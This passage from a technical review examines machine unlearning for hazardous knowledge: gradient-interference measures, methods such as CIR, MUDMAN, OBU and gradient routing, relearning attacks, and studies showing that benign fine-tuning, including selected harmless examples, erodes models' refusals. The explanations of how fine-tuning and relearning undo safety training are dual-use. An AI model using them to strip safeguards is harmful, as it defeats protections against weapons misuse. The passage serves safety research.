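2. computes the retain gradient at the point this movement would reach, and uses it to choose a step that lowers the retain loss;
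3. takes that step and also moves the model some way along the forgetting direction.

If θ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients, the movement in the first step produces sin θ times as much forgetting as an unrestricted movement of the same length. This fraction is 99.5% when the cosine of θ is 0.1 and 44% when it is 0.9.

On TOFU, ROSU scored 0.58 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and usefulness, compared with 0.61 for a model that had never trained on the forgotten authors. ROSU's usefulness score was 0.82, compared with 0.99. High coupling therefore increased the loss of usefulness from forgetting but did not prevent forgetting.

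The image results only partly support coupling as the explanation for ROSU's success. The table compares ROSU with UAM, a similar method without the right-angle restriction. Each score is the sum of the differences between a model's accuracy and a retrained model's accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images, so lower is better.

| Task | Coupling | UAM | ROSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | Low | 0.83 | 0.17 |
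| CIFAR-10, random 10% | High | 2.43 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | Low | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-100, random 10% | High | 2.54 | 0.67 |

ROSU gained more points where coupling was high, as its theory predicts. Its advantage should be small where coupling is low, because the restriction barely changes the movement there. But on CIFAR-100, ROSU reduced the difference by 90% for whole classes and by 74% for random images. Other parts of the method must also help, perhaps the extra movement in the third step.

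Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues (2025), in *Go Beyond Your Means*, measured the same cosine while a ResNet18 classifier was forgetting ImageNet images. The cosine stayed away from zero, but the gradients were not highly aligned, whether the classifier was forgetting whole classes or random images. In the ROSU experiments, the gradients for random images were almost perfectly aligned. Those experiments used a different dataset and measured the cosine before unlearning instead of during it. Noise could also have lowered the cosine in *Go Beyond Your Means* if the batches were small.

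### Changing the agreement during training

Unlearning can change the cosine between the retain and forget gradients. *UNO* (2025) replaced golden retrievers with labradors in a generative image model trained on ImageNet. As the model forgot, the cosine fell on average over ten runs. This happened even with a gradient surgery method that doesn't explicitly push the gradients towards a right angle.

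Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, trained for agreement indirectly. Their method, LUR, borrows from meta-learning, in which a model learns in a way that makes its later learning steps work better. It first takes a trial step of size α to lower the retain loss L_r, then evaluates the forget loss L_f at the new point. The objective is

L_r(θ) + L_f(θ − α∇L_r(θ)),

where θ now stands for the model's parameters. To first order, the second term equals

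L_f(θ) − α⟨∇L_f(θ), ∇L_r(θ)⟩.

Minimising this expression lowers the forget loss L_f and increases the inner product of the two gradients. L_f is low when the model has forgotten, so a positive inner product is good here, the reverse of ROSU's coupling.

When classifiers were trained to forget random images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the cosine stayed higher under LUR than under the ordinary sum of the two losses. The effect on the final models was mixed. On CIFAR-10, Patel and Qiu averaged each model's difference from a retrained one over four measures. LUR came closest to the retrained model when 10% of the images had to be forgotten, with a difference of 0.89 points against 1.62 for the next best method. When half had to be forgotten, SalUn, an earlier method, came closer than LUR, with a difference of 2.18 points against 2.62.

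The choice of training objective can change the cosine between the gradients, so a favourable value is weaker evidence of separability if the training method was designed to produce it.

### Why one cosine is too coarse

The cosine between average gradients can hide conflict with individual examples. Suppose two retained examples have the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the forget gradient is (0, 1). The average retain gradient is (1, 0), so its cosine with the forget gradient is 0. Yet a step along the forget gradient raises the loss on the first retained example and lowers the loss on the second by the same amount, leaving the average retain loss unchanged.

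Shamsian and colleagues' OrthoGrad method removes the part of the forget gradient that lies in the space spanned by the individual retain gradients. In this example nothing would be left, because the gradients of two retained examples already span the whole two-parameter space. A large network has far more parameters than a batch has examples, so many directions usually remain. ROSU also came closer to retraining on CIFAR-100 when it protected the gradients of several sampled examples instead of one average. With eight examples, its difference from retraining for random images fell from 0.67 to 0.18, although protecting four examples worked less well than protecting two.

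#### Conflict along each direction

The cosine can also hide opposite effects in different directions within a weight matrix. Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, define a separate alignment for each direction. Let G_f and G_r be the gradients of the forgetting and retaining losses for one matrix, where a low forgetting loss again means that the model has forgotten. Singular value decomposition of their sum gives a set of input directions v_i, each with a strength σ_i. The alignment along v_i is

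a(v_i) = ⟨G_f v_i, G_r v_i⟩ / (‖G_f v_i‖ ‖G_r v_i‖).

The measure ranges from −1, for complete conflict, to 1. Over a full set of perpendicular directions, the numerators add up to the ordinary inner product of the two gradients, so positive and negative numerators can cancel.

For example, take a matrix with two rows and two columns whose gradients are zero except on the diagonal:

| | First direction | Second direction | Total |
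|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting gradient | 1 | 2 | |
| Retaining gradient | 2 | −1 | |
| Product | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Alignment | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The overall cosine is 0, although the gradients agree completely in one direction and conflict completely in the other. The gradients sum to 3 in the first direction and 1 in the second. With a step size of 0.1, a step along both directions lowers each loss by 0.5. A step along the first direction alone lowers the forgetting loss by 0.3 and the retaining loss by 0.6, so dropping the conflicting direction protects retention but slows forgetting.

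If the forgetting and retaining gradients were swapped, dropping the second direction would help forgetting instead of retention. Removing a conflicting direction helps whichever objective the combined update was making worse along it, and that is not always retention.

Reporting the positive and negative products separately, here 2 and −2, would be more informative. The same breakdown for two ordinary retain tasks would provide a baseline.

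Bai and colleagues' unlearning method drops the weakest directions of the combined gradient instead of calculating the alignments, because calculating them would require separate gradients and extra computation. They reason that two substantial gradients can have a small sum only if they mostly cancel. If a direction's strength σ_i is at most a fraction c of a lower bound on ‖G_f v_i‖ + ‖G_r v_i‖, and c is below about 0.71, the alignment is at most 2c² − 1. In the example, the second direction has a strength of 1 and the two lengths add up to 3, so the alignment is at most about −0.78.

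But a direction can also be weak because neither gradient has much effect there, and then the limit isn't evidence either way about conflict. The unlearning results don't show which kind of weak direction is more common. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was made to forget 10% of its images, it differed from a retrained model by an average of 1.10 points with this method and 1.21 with SalUn. The average gain on TOFU was 0.0125. These improvements are too small to show that the weak directions contained most of the conflict.

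### Similar losses, different outputs

Even a perfect forecast of the loss might not show which facts unlearning has removed from the model. Suppose a forget set contains two facts. One model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.011. Both have an average cross-entropy of about 2.3, but the second model would still usually give one of the correct answers.

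*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) showed that networks with the same forget loss can behave differently. The experiments used several unlearning methods and ten random seeds to make small networks forget one class of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the forget loss matched that of a network retrained without the class, the methods still produced very different predictions and different accuracies on the forgotten class, and all of them could differ substantially from the retrained network. Similar weights didn't guarantee similar outputs either.

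#### Leverage

To explain these differences, Zhao and colleagues analyse linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. They define the leverage between a forget example x_f and any other example x_a as

K_af = x_aᵀ H⁻¹ x_f,

where H is the curvature of the retain loss, including a penalty on large weights. Leverage resembles an inner product but counts a direction more heavily if the retain data constrain it less.

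Forget self-leverage compares forget examples with each other or with themselves, and is high for an example that is unusual given the retain data. Retain cross-leverage compares retain examples with forget examples, and measures how far a change aimed at the forget set spreads to outputs that should stay the same.

A common unlearning method minimises the retain loss minus ρ times the forget loss. For a single forget example, the difference between its output on x_a and the retrained model's output is

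(ρ/n) K_af e / (1 − (ρ/n) K_ff),

where n is the number of training examples, K_ff is the forget example's self-leverage, and e is the retrained model's error on it. The formula requires the denominator to be positive.

Leverage can be large even when gradients are at right angles. Suppose H is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, the forget example is (1, 1), and a benign example is (1, −1). In linear regression each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so the two gradients are at right angles, and one gradient step on the forget example leaves the benign output unchanged. But their leverage is 1/1 − 1/0.1 = −9. When training also minimises the retain loss, it mostly changes the second input's weight, because doing so raises the retain loss only slightly, and this change strongly affects the benign example.

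Self-leverage, here 1/1 + 1/0.1 = 11, determines how quickly the benign output diverges from the retrained model's as ρ/n grows. The difference is 1.0 times e when ρ/n is 0.05 and 81 times e when it is 0.09. A modest increase in the weight on forgetting can therefore ruin an output whose gradient showed no conflict at the start.

The formulas are exact for linear regression but rely on a local approximation for neural networks. Zhao and colleagues test them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and extend the leverage diagnostics to language models. The linear theory provides a clear argument that a cosine of zero doesn't rule out side effects. The MNIST experiment mainly shows that researchers need to check outputs as well as losses.

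#### Is retraining the right standard?

A model retrained without the data is a natural standard for deleting someone's personal data, but it may be the wrong one for removing hazardous knowledge. Wang and colleagues instead aim to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible, even if a retrained model would still have it.

Matching a retrained model can conflict with removing hazardous knowledge. In the linear theory, if the original model fits every forget example with no error, so does the retrained model, because the retain data already determine the answers. Likewise, a language model trained only on benign science might still work out some dangerous facts. Unlearning that matched this model would meet the retraining standard but still be unsafe. For hazardous knowledge, the difference from the retrained model is therefore most useful on the retain set, where it can reveal unwanted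 changes.

### How close the tests come to hazardous knowledge

Nearly all of these experiments use stand-ins for hazardous knowledge in language models. The G-effect results and the only high coupling figure for a language model come from TOFU. The cosines reported for OrthoGrad, UNO and LUR come from image models, as does the direct comparison of outputs at equal forget loss.

TOFU is useful because researchers know exactly which facts the model learned and can train a comparison model without them. But the model learned those facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and nothing else it knows supports them. Models learn hazardous science during pretraining, from many sources and alongside the benign science that explains it. Low coupling for image classes is weak evidence about hazardous knowledge. Forgetting an image class resembles unlearning a subject in that the forget set has its own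 topic, but ordinary chemistry can help someone reconstruct a dangerous procedure in a way that pictures of cats can't help someone work out what an aeroplane looks like.

The one direct test used ROSU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 28.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.0%. This is evidence that the model's answers to the two sets of questions are largely separable, but it doesn't show that low gradient interference was the reason.

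The set-up was also poorly suited to measuring interference at the start of training. ROSU's losses for WMDP compared the model's internal activations with those of the original model, so the retain loss began near zero and had almost no gradient. As with a KL loss, a gradient cosine at that point would have been mostly noise.

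## Testing separability by removing the hazardous knowledge

A gradient cosine predicts what else a model would lose if a developer removed its hazardous knowledge. Researchers can test the prediction by removing that knowledge and measuring the damage. Many of these experiments use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the multiple-choice benchmark from the ROSU experiment. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, and guessing scores 25%.

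The researcher needs to measure how much hazardous knowledge the model has lost, how well it still answers benign questions in the same field, and whether the lost knowledge returns after further training. WMDP measures only the first, and imperfectly. A model that refuses to choose an option is marked wrong even if it knows the answer. Sondej and Yang (2025) also found, in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, that some questions are easy to guess. In the cybersecurity part, the correct option was the longest in 52% of the questions on which accuracy recovered after retraining, compared with 14% of the rest.

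The most informative test of recovery comes from Deeb and Roger. A researcher makes a model unlearn a set of facts, retrains it on 80% of them, and tests it on the other 20%. If accuracy on that 20% recovers, the model must still have contained those facts, apart from any it can guess, because the retraining text did not include them. Deeb and Roger found that existing unlearning methods mostly failed this test.

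### What unlearning one fact does to others

Sondej and Yang first computed the weight update that would make Llama-3.2-1B unlearn a harmless fact, "The capital of France is Paris", and compared it with the updates for other statements.

| Statement | Cosine with the Paris update |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 0.84 |
| The Paris fact in German | 0.54 |
| The Paris fact in Spanish | 0.48 |
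| The Paris fact in Russian | 0.16 |
| The Paris fact in Portuguese | 0.04 |
| More distant facts in English | about 0.08 |

Sondej and Yang describe the first row as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris. The 84% figure is a first-order prediction from the cosine, not a measured loss of recall.

The cosine depends more on the wording than on the fact. It is 0.84 for a different fact in the same English sentence, but 0.04 for the same fact in Portuguese.

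As with the matched texts earlier, similar activation and error vectors give similar updates. Suppose the activations are (3, 1, 0) for Paris and (3, 0, 1) for Madrid, where the first number represents everything the sentences share. Their cosine is 0.9. If the error vectors are also (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), the updates have a cosine of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Deleting the first number from all four vectors reduces the updates' cosine to 0.

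This selectivity makes the update less effective. In the example, a step along the remaining update lowers the model's confidence in Paris by only a tenth as much as a step of the same length along the original update.

### Collapsing the common directions

CIR applies this idea to the MLP layers:

1. Run the model on the forget set and store the activation and error vectors at each layer.
2. Find the mean of each kind of vector and its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.
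3. On the next pass through the forget set, project out the mean and the strongest components, 24 for activations and 36 for error vectors.
4. Multiply what is left to get the weight update, and apply it. A step on retain data can follow.
5. Recompute the components after every pass.

The unlearning loss is the inner product between an MLP layer's current and original outputs, and training stops reducing it once it reaches zero. Sondej and Yang first tried a loss on the answer's tokens, which stopped the model from producing the answer, but the model could still pick it from a list of options.

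CIR protects whatever is common across the forget sentences, rather than using a retain gradient to decide what to protect. This assumes that the common part is harmless, which is reasonable for isolated facts. Sondej and Yang point out that the assumption may fail for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose harmful directions may be common in ordinary text.

Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts that the model knew. They stopped CIR when the loss on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%, then retrained the model on other facts from the same field. The two baselines were Gradient Difference, which raises the loss on data to forget while lowering it on data to retain, and Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations away from their original directions. Neither baseline lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point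 within the 0.1% limit, so Sondej and Yang let both raise the WikiText loss by up to 3%.

Even so, CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy was 80 times the best baseline's in biology and 30 times the best baseline's in cybersecurity. The ratios are this large partly because the baselines achieved so little. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so the best baseline's lasting reduction in biology was less than one point.

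The result shows that a model can lose specific hazardous facts with almost no general damage, even though facts of similar form can have very similar gradients. It doesn't show how much benign biology knowledge survived, because WikiText covers all subjects. Projection also wasn't enough by itself, since without training on retain data, accuracy after the attack was 51% in biology and 41% in cybersecurity, well above chance. A few hundred facts are also far fewer than a developer would have to remove to make a model safe in either field.

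#### Damage and recovery

Sondej and Yang also continued 50 unlearning runs past the point where the retain loss had risen by 0.1% (for example, from 2.5 to 2.5025). Retraining usually reversed the unlearning done after that point, but accuracy never recovered beyond its level at that point.

They think that side effects and recovery have the same cause. Unlearning that damages general representations lowers accuracy on hazardous questions too. But an attacker's text relies on the same general representations, so training on it repairs them and the hazardous answers come back. If this is right, a rising retain loss is a sign that the developer is no longer removing the hazardous facts themselves.

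The exact threshold is less certain, because Sondej and Yang chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest value for which the pattern held. In a separate cybersecurity test, letting CIR continue to 1% brought little lasting benefit, which fits their account.

### Updating only where the signs agree

An earlier method, described in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025), uses the retain gradient directly. It changes a weight only if its unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign. Both gradients come from losses that training lowers, so to first order every permitted change also helps retention.

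This rule is much stricter than projection. If the unlearning gradient is (3, 1) and the retain gradient is (−1, 2), only the second weight may change, and the masked gradient is (0, 1). A step of 0.1 lowers the unlearning loss by 0.1, compared with 1.0 without the mask and 0.98 with projection. In return, the retain loss falls by 0.2.

MUDMAN combines the mask with two other components. It periodically copies the model and trains the copy on the forget set, as an attacker would, then uses the copy to compute the unlearning gradient. Training the copy is meant to reactivate knowledge that the main model still contains but has stopped using, so that the gradient can target it. MUDMAN also rescales each unlearning gradient to a fixed length, since the gradients otherwise shrink and unlearning slows down.

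Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement on models with up to a billion parameters over TAR, an earlier method that also trains against a simulated attacker. The mask accounted for most of the gain. This is evidence that avoiding conflict makes removal last, but a random mask would be a useful control, since deleting at random worked about as well as deleting by sign in Kurin and colleagues' multi-task experiments.

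The test for side effects also omitted the subjects where entanglement is most likely. In the WMDP experiments, the team rejected runs that lost more than a point on MMLU, but excluded all questions about biology and health from that check.

Sondej and Yang later found that masking single weights still allows some damage, because the retain examples never exactly match the affected knowledge. In the capital-city example, they used the Rome fact to decide which weights to protect and then measured the damage to the Madrid fact. With masks on single weights, this damage was 33% of the effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Masking whole rows and columns reduced it to 5%.

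### Protecting benign activations

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* protects activations instead. The method, OBU, runs benign questions from hazardous fields through the model and finds the fewest activation directions that hold 95% of the energy. If V is a matrix whose columns are these directions, a weight change ΔW alters the layer's output for an activation h by

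ΔW (h − VVᵀh).

The change in the layer's output is zero for any activation that lies entirely within the protected directions, however large the weight change, whereas gradient projection protects a loss only to first order.

In the attention output matrices of the last quarter of layers, the protected directions filled an average of 8% of the dimensions. Even this small a share could limit unlearning, because the hazardous activations might lie mostly within it. The share depends on the number of questions. In another part of the network, it rose from 16.0% with 100 questions to 26.6% with 500.

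The removal results varied greatly between models. The table gives percentages before and after OBU trained small LoRA updates to raise the loss on hacking texts. Compliance is the share of hazardous requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Compliance | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
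| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

After OBU, Qwen refused far more hazardous requests but lost hardly any of the knowledge that WMDP tests. OBU never trained it to refuse, but making hazardous text less likely apparently left refusal as the most likely response. That would explain why SmolLM, which almost never refused to begin with, didn't change.

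Granite was the only model whose WMDP score fell close to chance, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Protecting 99% of the benign energy instead of 95% raised MMLU to 43.3%, but also raised the WMDP score to 33.3%. For this model and method, hazardous and benign knowledge were entangled despite the small benign subspace.

Qwen's WMDP score did not recover during 100 steps of retraining, but the model in that test had lost only about a point. That is roughly the sampling error on 1,987 questions, so there was almost nothing to recover. The check on benign questions was also weak because it measured only whether the model answered, not whether its answers were correct.

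### Repairing the closest benign knowledge

Average performance on a retain set can hide damage to the examples most like the forget set. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the retain set in two. If a classifier has to forget one type of image within a broader class, the rest of that class is the adjacent set and everything else is the remote set.

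The method has two phases. The first raises the loss on the forget set while an automatically adjusted penalty holds the loss on the remote set at its original value. This phase leaves out the adjacent set because its gradients would conflict with forgetting, so performance on that set usually drops. The second phase restores performance on the adjacent set, using gradient projection to keep the forget and remote losses unchanged.

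Ordinary projection failed in the second phase. The average forget loss stayed level, but the classifier steadily regained accuracy on the images it was supposed to forget. The loss fell close to zero on some of those images and rose on others, as in the earlier example of two facts with the same average loss.

Cheng and colleagues solve this by also protecting the distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and after repair and penalise the squared differences between losses at the same rank. If repair turned two losses of 2.3 into 0.1 and 4.5, the penalty would be large even though the average hadn't changed.

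Repairing a model's knowledge of benign virology could therefore restore some dangerous facts while the average forget loss still looks safe. A developer using projection would have to check individual facts after the repair.

### Leaving the knowledge in place

Another response to entanglement is to keep the hazardous knowledge and control when the model uses it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes Token Inoculation, a method that marks hazardous sentences with a special token during further pretraining. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse them when it is absent. The provider never supplies the token to ordinary users.

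Lee and colleagues compared this with ordinary refusal training and with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, with MMLU averaged over biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Training | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
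| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |

Token Inoculation's training deliberately taught the hazardous answers, yet its WMDP score alone would suggest that it removed more knowledge than RMU. The score fell below chance because refusals count as wrong answers. A low WMDP score alone therefore doesn't show that a developer has separated hazardous knowledge from benign knowledge.

RMU has the opposite weakness when models write their own answers. With RMU, only 8.4% of answers to hazardous questions were correct, but 13.8% contained usable hazardous detail, compared with 6.9% with Token Inoculation. With Token Inoculation, models refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions, but also 30.1% of the ordinary virology questions.

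Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely if it retains knowledge of the hazardous subject. To test this, they varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge confined their refusals more closely to hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. If they are right, removing hazardous knowledge makes a model worse at identifying which questions to refuse, an effect that a capability gradient would not measure. But the method works only while the provider controls the weights, since anyone else who had them could train the model to answer without the token.

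### Does entanglement belong to the knowledge or the network?

All of these methods start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. If removing that material damages benign performance, hazardous and benign science may depend on the same facts, or the network may have stored different facts in the same weights. The second explanation must be partly true, because Wybitul and colleagues changed how much damage unlearning biology caused by changing only how they trained their small models.

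Data filtering helps distinguish these explanations. If a developer trains a new model without the hazardous text, any loss of benign ability must come from overlap between hazardous and benign knowledge or from useful text that the filter removed by mistake. If unlearning the same material from an ordinary model causes a larger loss, the difference reflects how that model stored the material.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from language models while keeping knowledge of biology. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used a classifier to remove medical tokens from otherwise useful documents. The largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, yielding a model that predicted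 medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. Its biology score fell slightly, and its scores in other subjects didn't fall noticeably. Medical and biological knowledge therefore seem largely separable, at least for small models and multiple-choice tests.

Filtering can be less precise in practice. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous biology from the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and the filter removed over 8% of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

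Rathi and Radford also found that filtering made refusal easier to teach, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. After refusal training, the model trained with medical tokens filtered out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. But this model only had to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar material, and it was worse than the unfiltered model at telling two medical fields apart. Refusing dangerous virology while answering ordinary virology requires that finer distinction, so both findings could be right.

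#### Choosing where knowledge goes

Gradient routing keeps the hazardous text but controls which weights learn from it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and sent the updates from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those dimensions.

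Deletion alone was not selective, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and 1.94 on general text. After 32 steps of repair on general text and a short attempt to restore the biology with two examples, the increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on general text. The biology increase was nearly the same when Cloud and colleagues left out the 20 routed tokens, so the deleted dimensions had also absorbed related knowledge.

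Shilov and colleagues refined this into selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. On a sample of other articles, the model trained with those weights switched off. Training on the remaining articles, which could include some biology, updated all the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

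The model lost more biology knowledge than models trained on filtered data, at the same level of general performance. The paper gives two figures for the penalty, about 5% and 6% of the training compute. Filtering out only biology articles also raised the loss on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, even though those subjects then made up more of the training. That part of the penalty probably reflects real overlap between biology and those subjects.

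Masking also works when some labels are missing. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, a leak of 0.7%. The unlabelled Spanish mostly updated the weights that already specialised in Spanish.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) give each hazardous field its own removable module. Their method, GRAM, keeps a shared core network active for all text. It trains each module on text from its field, plus some general text so that the core works with or without the module. They measure the result as a compute ratio, the fraction of ordinary training compute needed to reach the same loss.

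In a test on children's stories, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 on both for filtering. GRAM also closely matched filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When only half of the training data was labeled, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 on the removed fields compared with 0.85. GRAM requires one training run to cover all combinations of fields, whereas filtering requires a new run for each combination.

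These results show that much of the entanglement in an ordinary model comes from training. But the experiments mostly separate one field from another, such as virology from nuclear physics, rather than dangerous virology from the virology that vaccine researchers need. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap substantially. Cloud and colleagues hope routing will improve the trade-off but don't expect the trade-off to disappear.

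#### How quickly the knowledge returns

Any model can learn hazardous material with enough training on it, so fast relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there. A filtered model is a useful comparison because it never learned most of the material. If an unlearned model recovers much faster than a filtered one, it probably kept some of the knowledge.

The table shows how much text from the removed field each model needed to match the loss of an ordinary model. The biology figures come from Shilov and colleagues, and the medicine figures come from *DETER* (2026), which tested models with up to 1.03 billion parameters.

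| Removed field | Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | RMU | 13 million |
| Biology | Filtering out biology only | 85 million |
| Biology | Filtering out related subjects too | 92 million |
| Biology | Selective gradient masking | 92 million |
| Medicine | Filtering | 0.10 million |
| Medicine | Suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

RMU evidently left much of the biology knowledge in the model. The masked model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the training set contained, which suggests it had lost nearly all its knowledge specific to biology. Rathi and Radford found a similar contrast for medicine, where their token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU.

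The two filtering results differ by a factor of almost a thousand, so relearning speed must depend heavily on the model, the text and the attack. It is most informative when one study compares several methods under the same conditions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also found that an attacker could reverse filtering with relatively few resources, and recommends controlling access to models and data in addition to filtering.

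Suppression, the method in the last row, deliberately creates gradient conflict by training the model against medical text during pretraining. *DETER* warns that a larger model might have enough capacity to satisfy both objectives and keep the medical knowledge, and suggests also filtering the ordinary training data to reduce the conflict. Strong conflict during training therefore does not guarantee that the model has lost the knowledge.

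The cosine between hazardous and benign gradients in a finished model can't show how much of the interference comes from the knowledge itself and how much from the way the network stores it. A researcher could test this by training an ordinary model and a masked one on the same text, then comparing the cosine in each before deleting anything. If it were high only in the ordinary model, the interference would come mainly from how that model stored the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues compared only gradient lengths in different parts of their model, and they suggest studying gradient directions next.

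## Why low interference at the start may not last

A gradient cosine describes a model at one checkpoint, and training moves the model away from that checkpoint. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals even when its gradient is nearly at right angles to the safety gradient. For example, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.02 for film reviews, which implies almost no first-order damage, but many models refuse less after training on equally harmless text.

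Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained eight chat models on five harmless datasets, which gave 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, caused a rise this large in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, while training on school mathematics problems did so in only one model.

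Damage can also arrive late, as Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different amounts of Alpaca data:

| Training | Harmful requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |

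With LoRA, the model looked safe after 100 examples but had lost much of its tendency to refuse after 5,000, while its MMLU score fell by only three points. The last row is weaker evidence about safety in particular, because an MMLU score of 28% is close to guessing.

Neither study measured the cosine between Alpaca's gradient and a safety gradient, so the starting interference may have been larger than for film reviews, and probably was for some Alpaca examples.

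### What the starting gradient can predict

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradients to find the harmless examples that do the most damage. They took ten harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, and scored every example z in a harmless dataset by

⟨g(z), g_harm⟩ − ⟨g(z), g_safe⟩.

Here g(z) is the example's gradient scaled to length 1, and g_harm and g_safe are the average gradients for the harmful and safe answers. The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each response, which fits the finding that safety training mostly affects the opening. To first order, training on a high-scoring example makes the harmful answers more likely relative to the safe ones.

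They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca examples. Before this training, the model answered none of their harmful requests. Afterwards, it answered 66.5% of them when trained on the highest-scoring examples, 13.0% when trained on random ones and 3.8% when trained on the lowest-scoring ones. Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or mathematics. The starting gradient therefore helped predict later damage, even though the data looked harmless.

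The ranking failed when He and colleagues left out the safe answers. The highest-scoring examples then led to a rate of 46.6%, lower than the 53.1% from the lowest-scoring ones. This is probably because harmful and safe answers to the same request have a lot in common. Suppose g_harm is (10, 1) and g_safe is (10, −1). An example with gradient (1, 0) has an inner product of 10 with g_harm, and one with gradient (0.8, 0.6) has 8.6, so the first ranks higher. But only training on the second favours harmful answers over safe ones. Subtracting each example's inner product with g_safe gives 0 and 1.2, which is the right order.

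Guo and colleagues later trained Llama 3.1 on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. The model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it. As they describe it, however, their ranking compared examples only with harmful answers, the version of the method that had failed before. A second ranking method was worse at finding safe examples. Models trained on its selections answered 62% to 71% of harmful requests, depending on the model version, and for one version the selections did more damage than random examples. These rankings miss much of the danger, and the examples they selected may still have conflicted with safety.

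### Steep directions around a flat point

Even a perfect measurement of the initial gradient conflict could miss damage to safety. A model that already refuses well is close to a minimum of its safety loss, where the gradient is nearly zero. The damage then depends on how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from that minimum. For a parameter change Δθ, the Fisher-weighted formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ estimates this rise.

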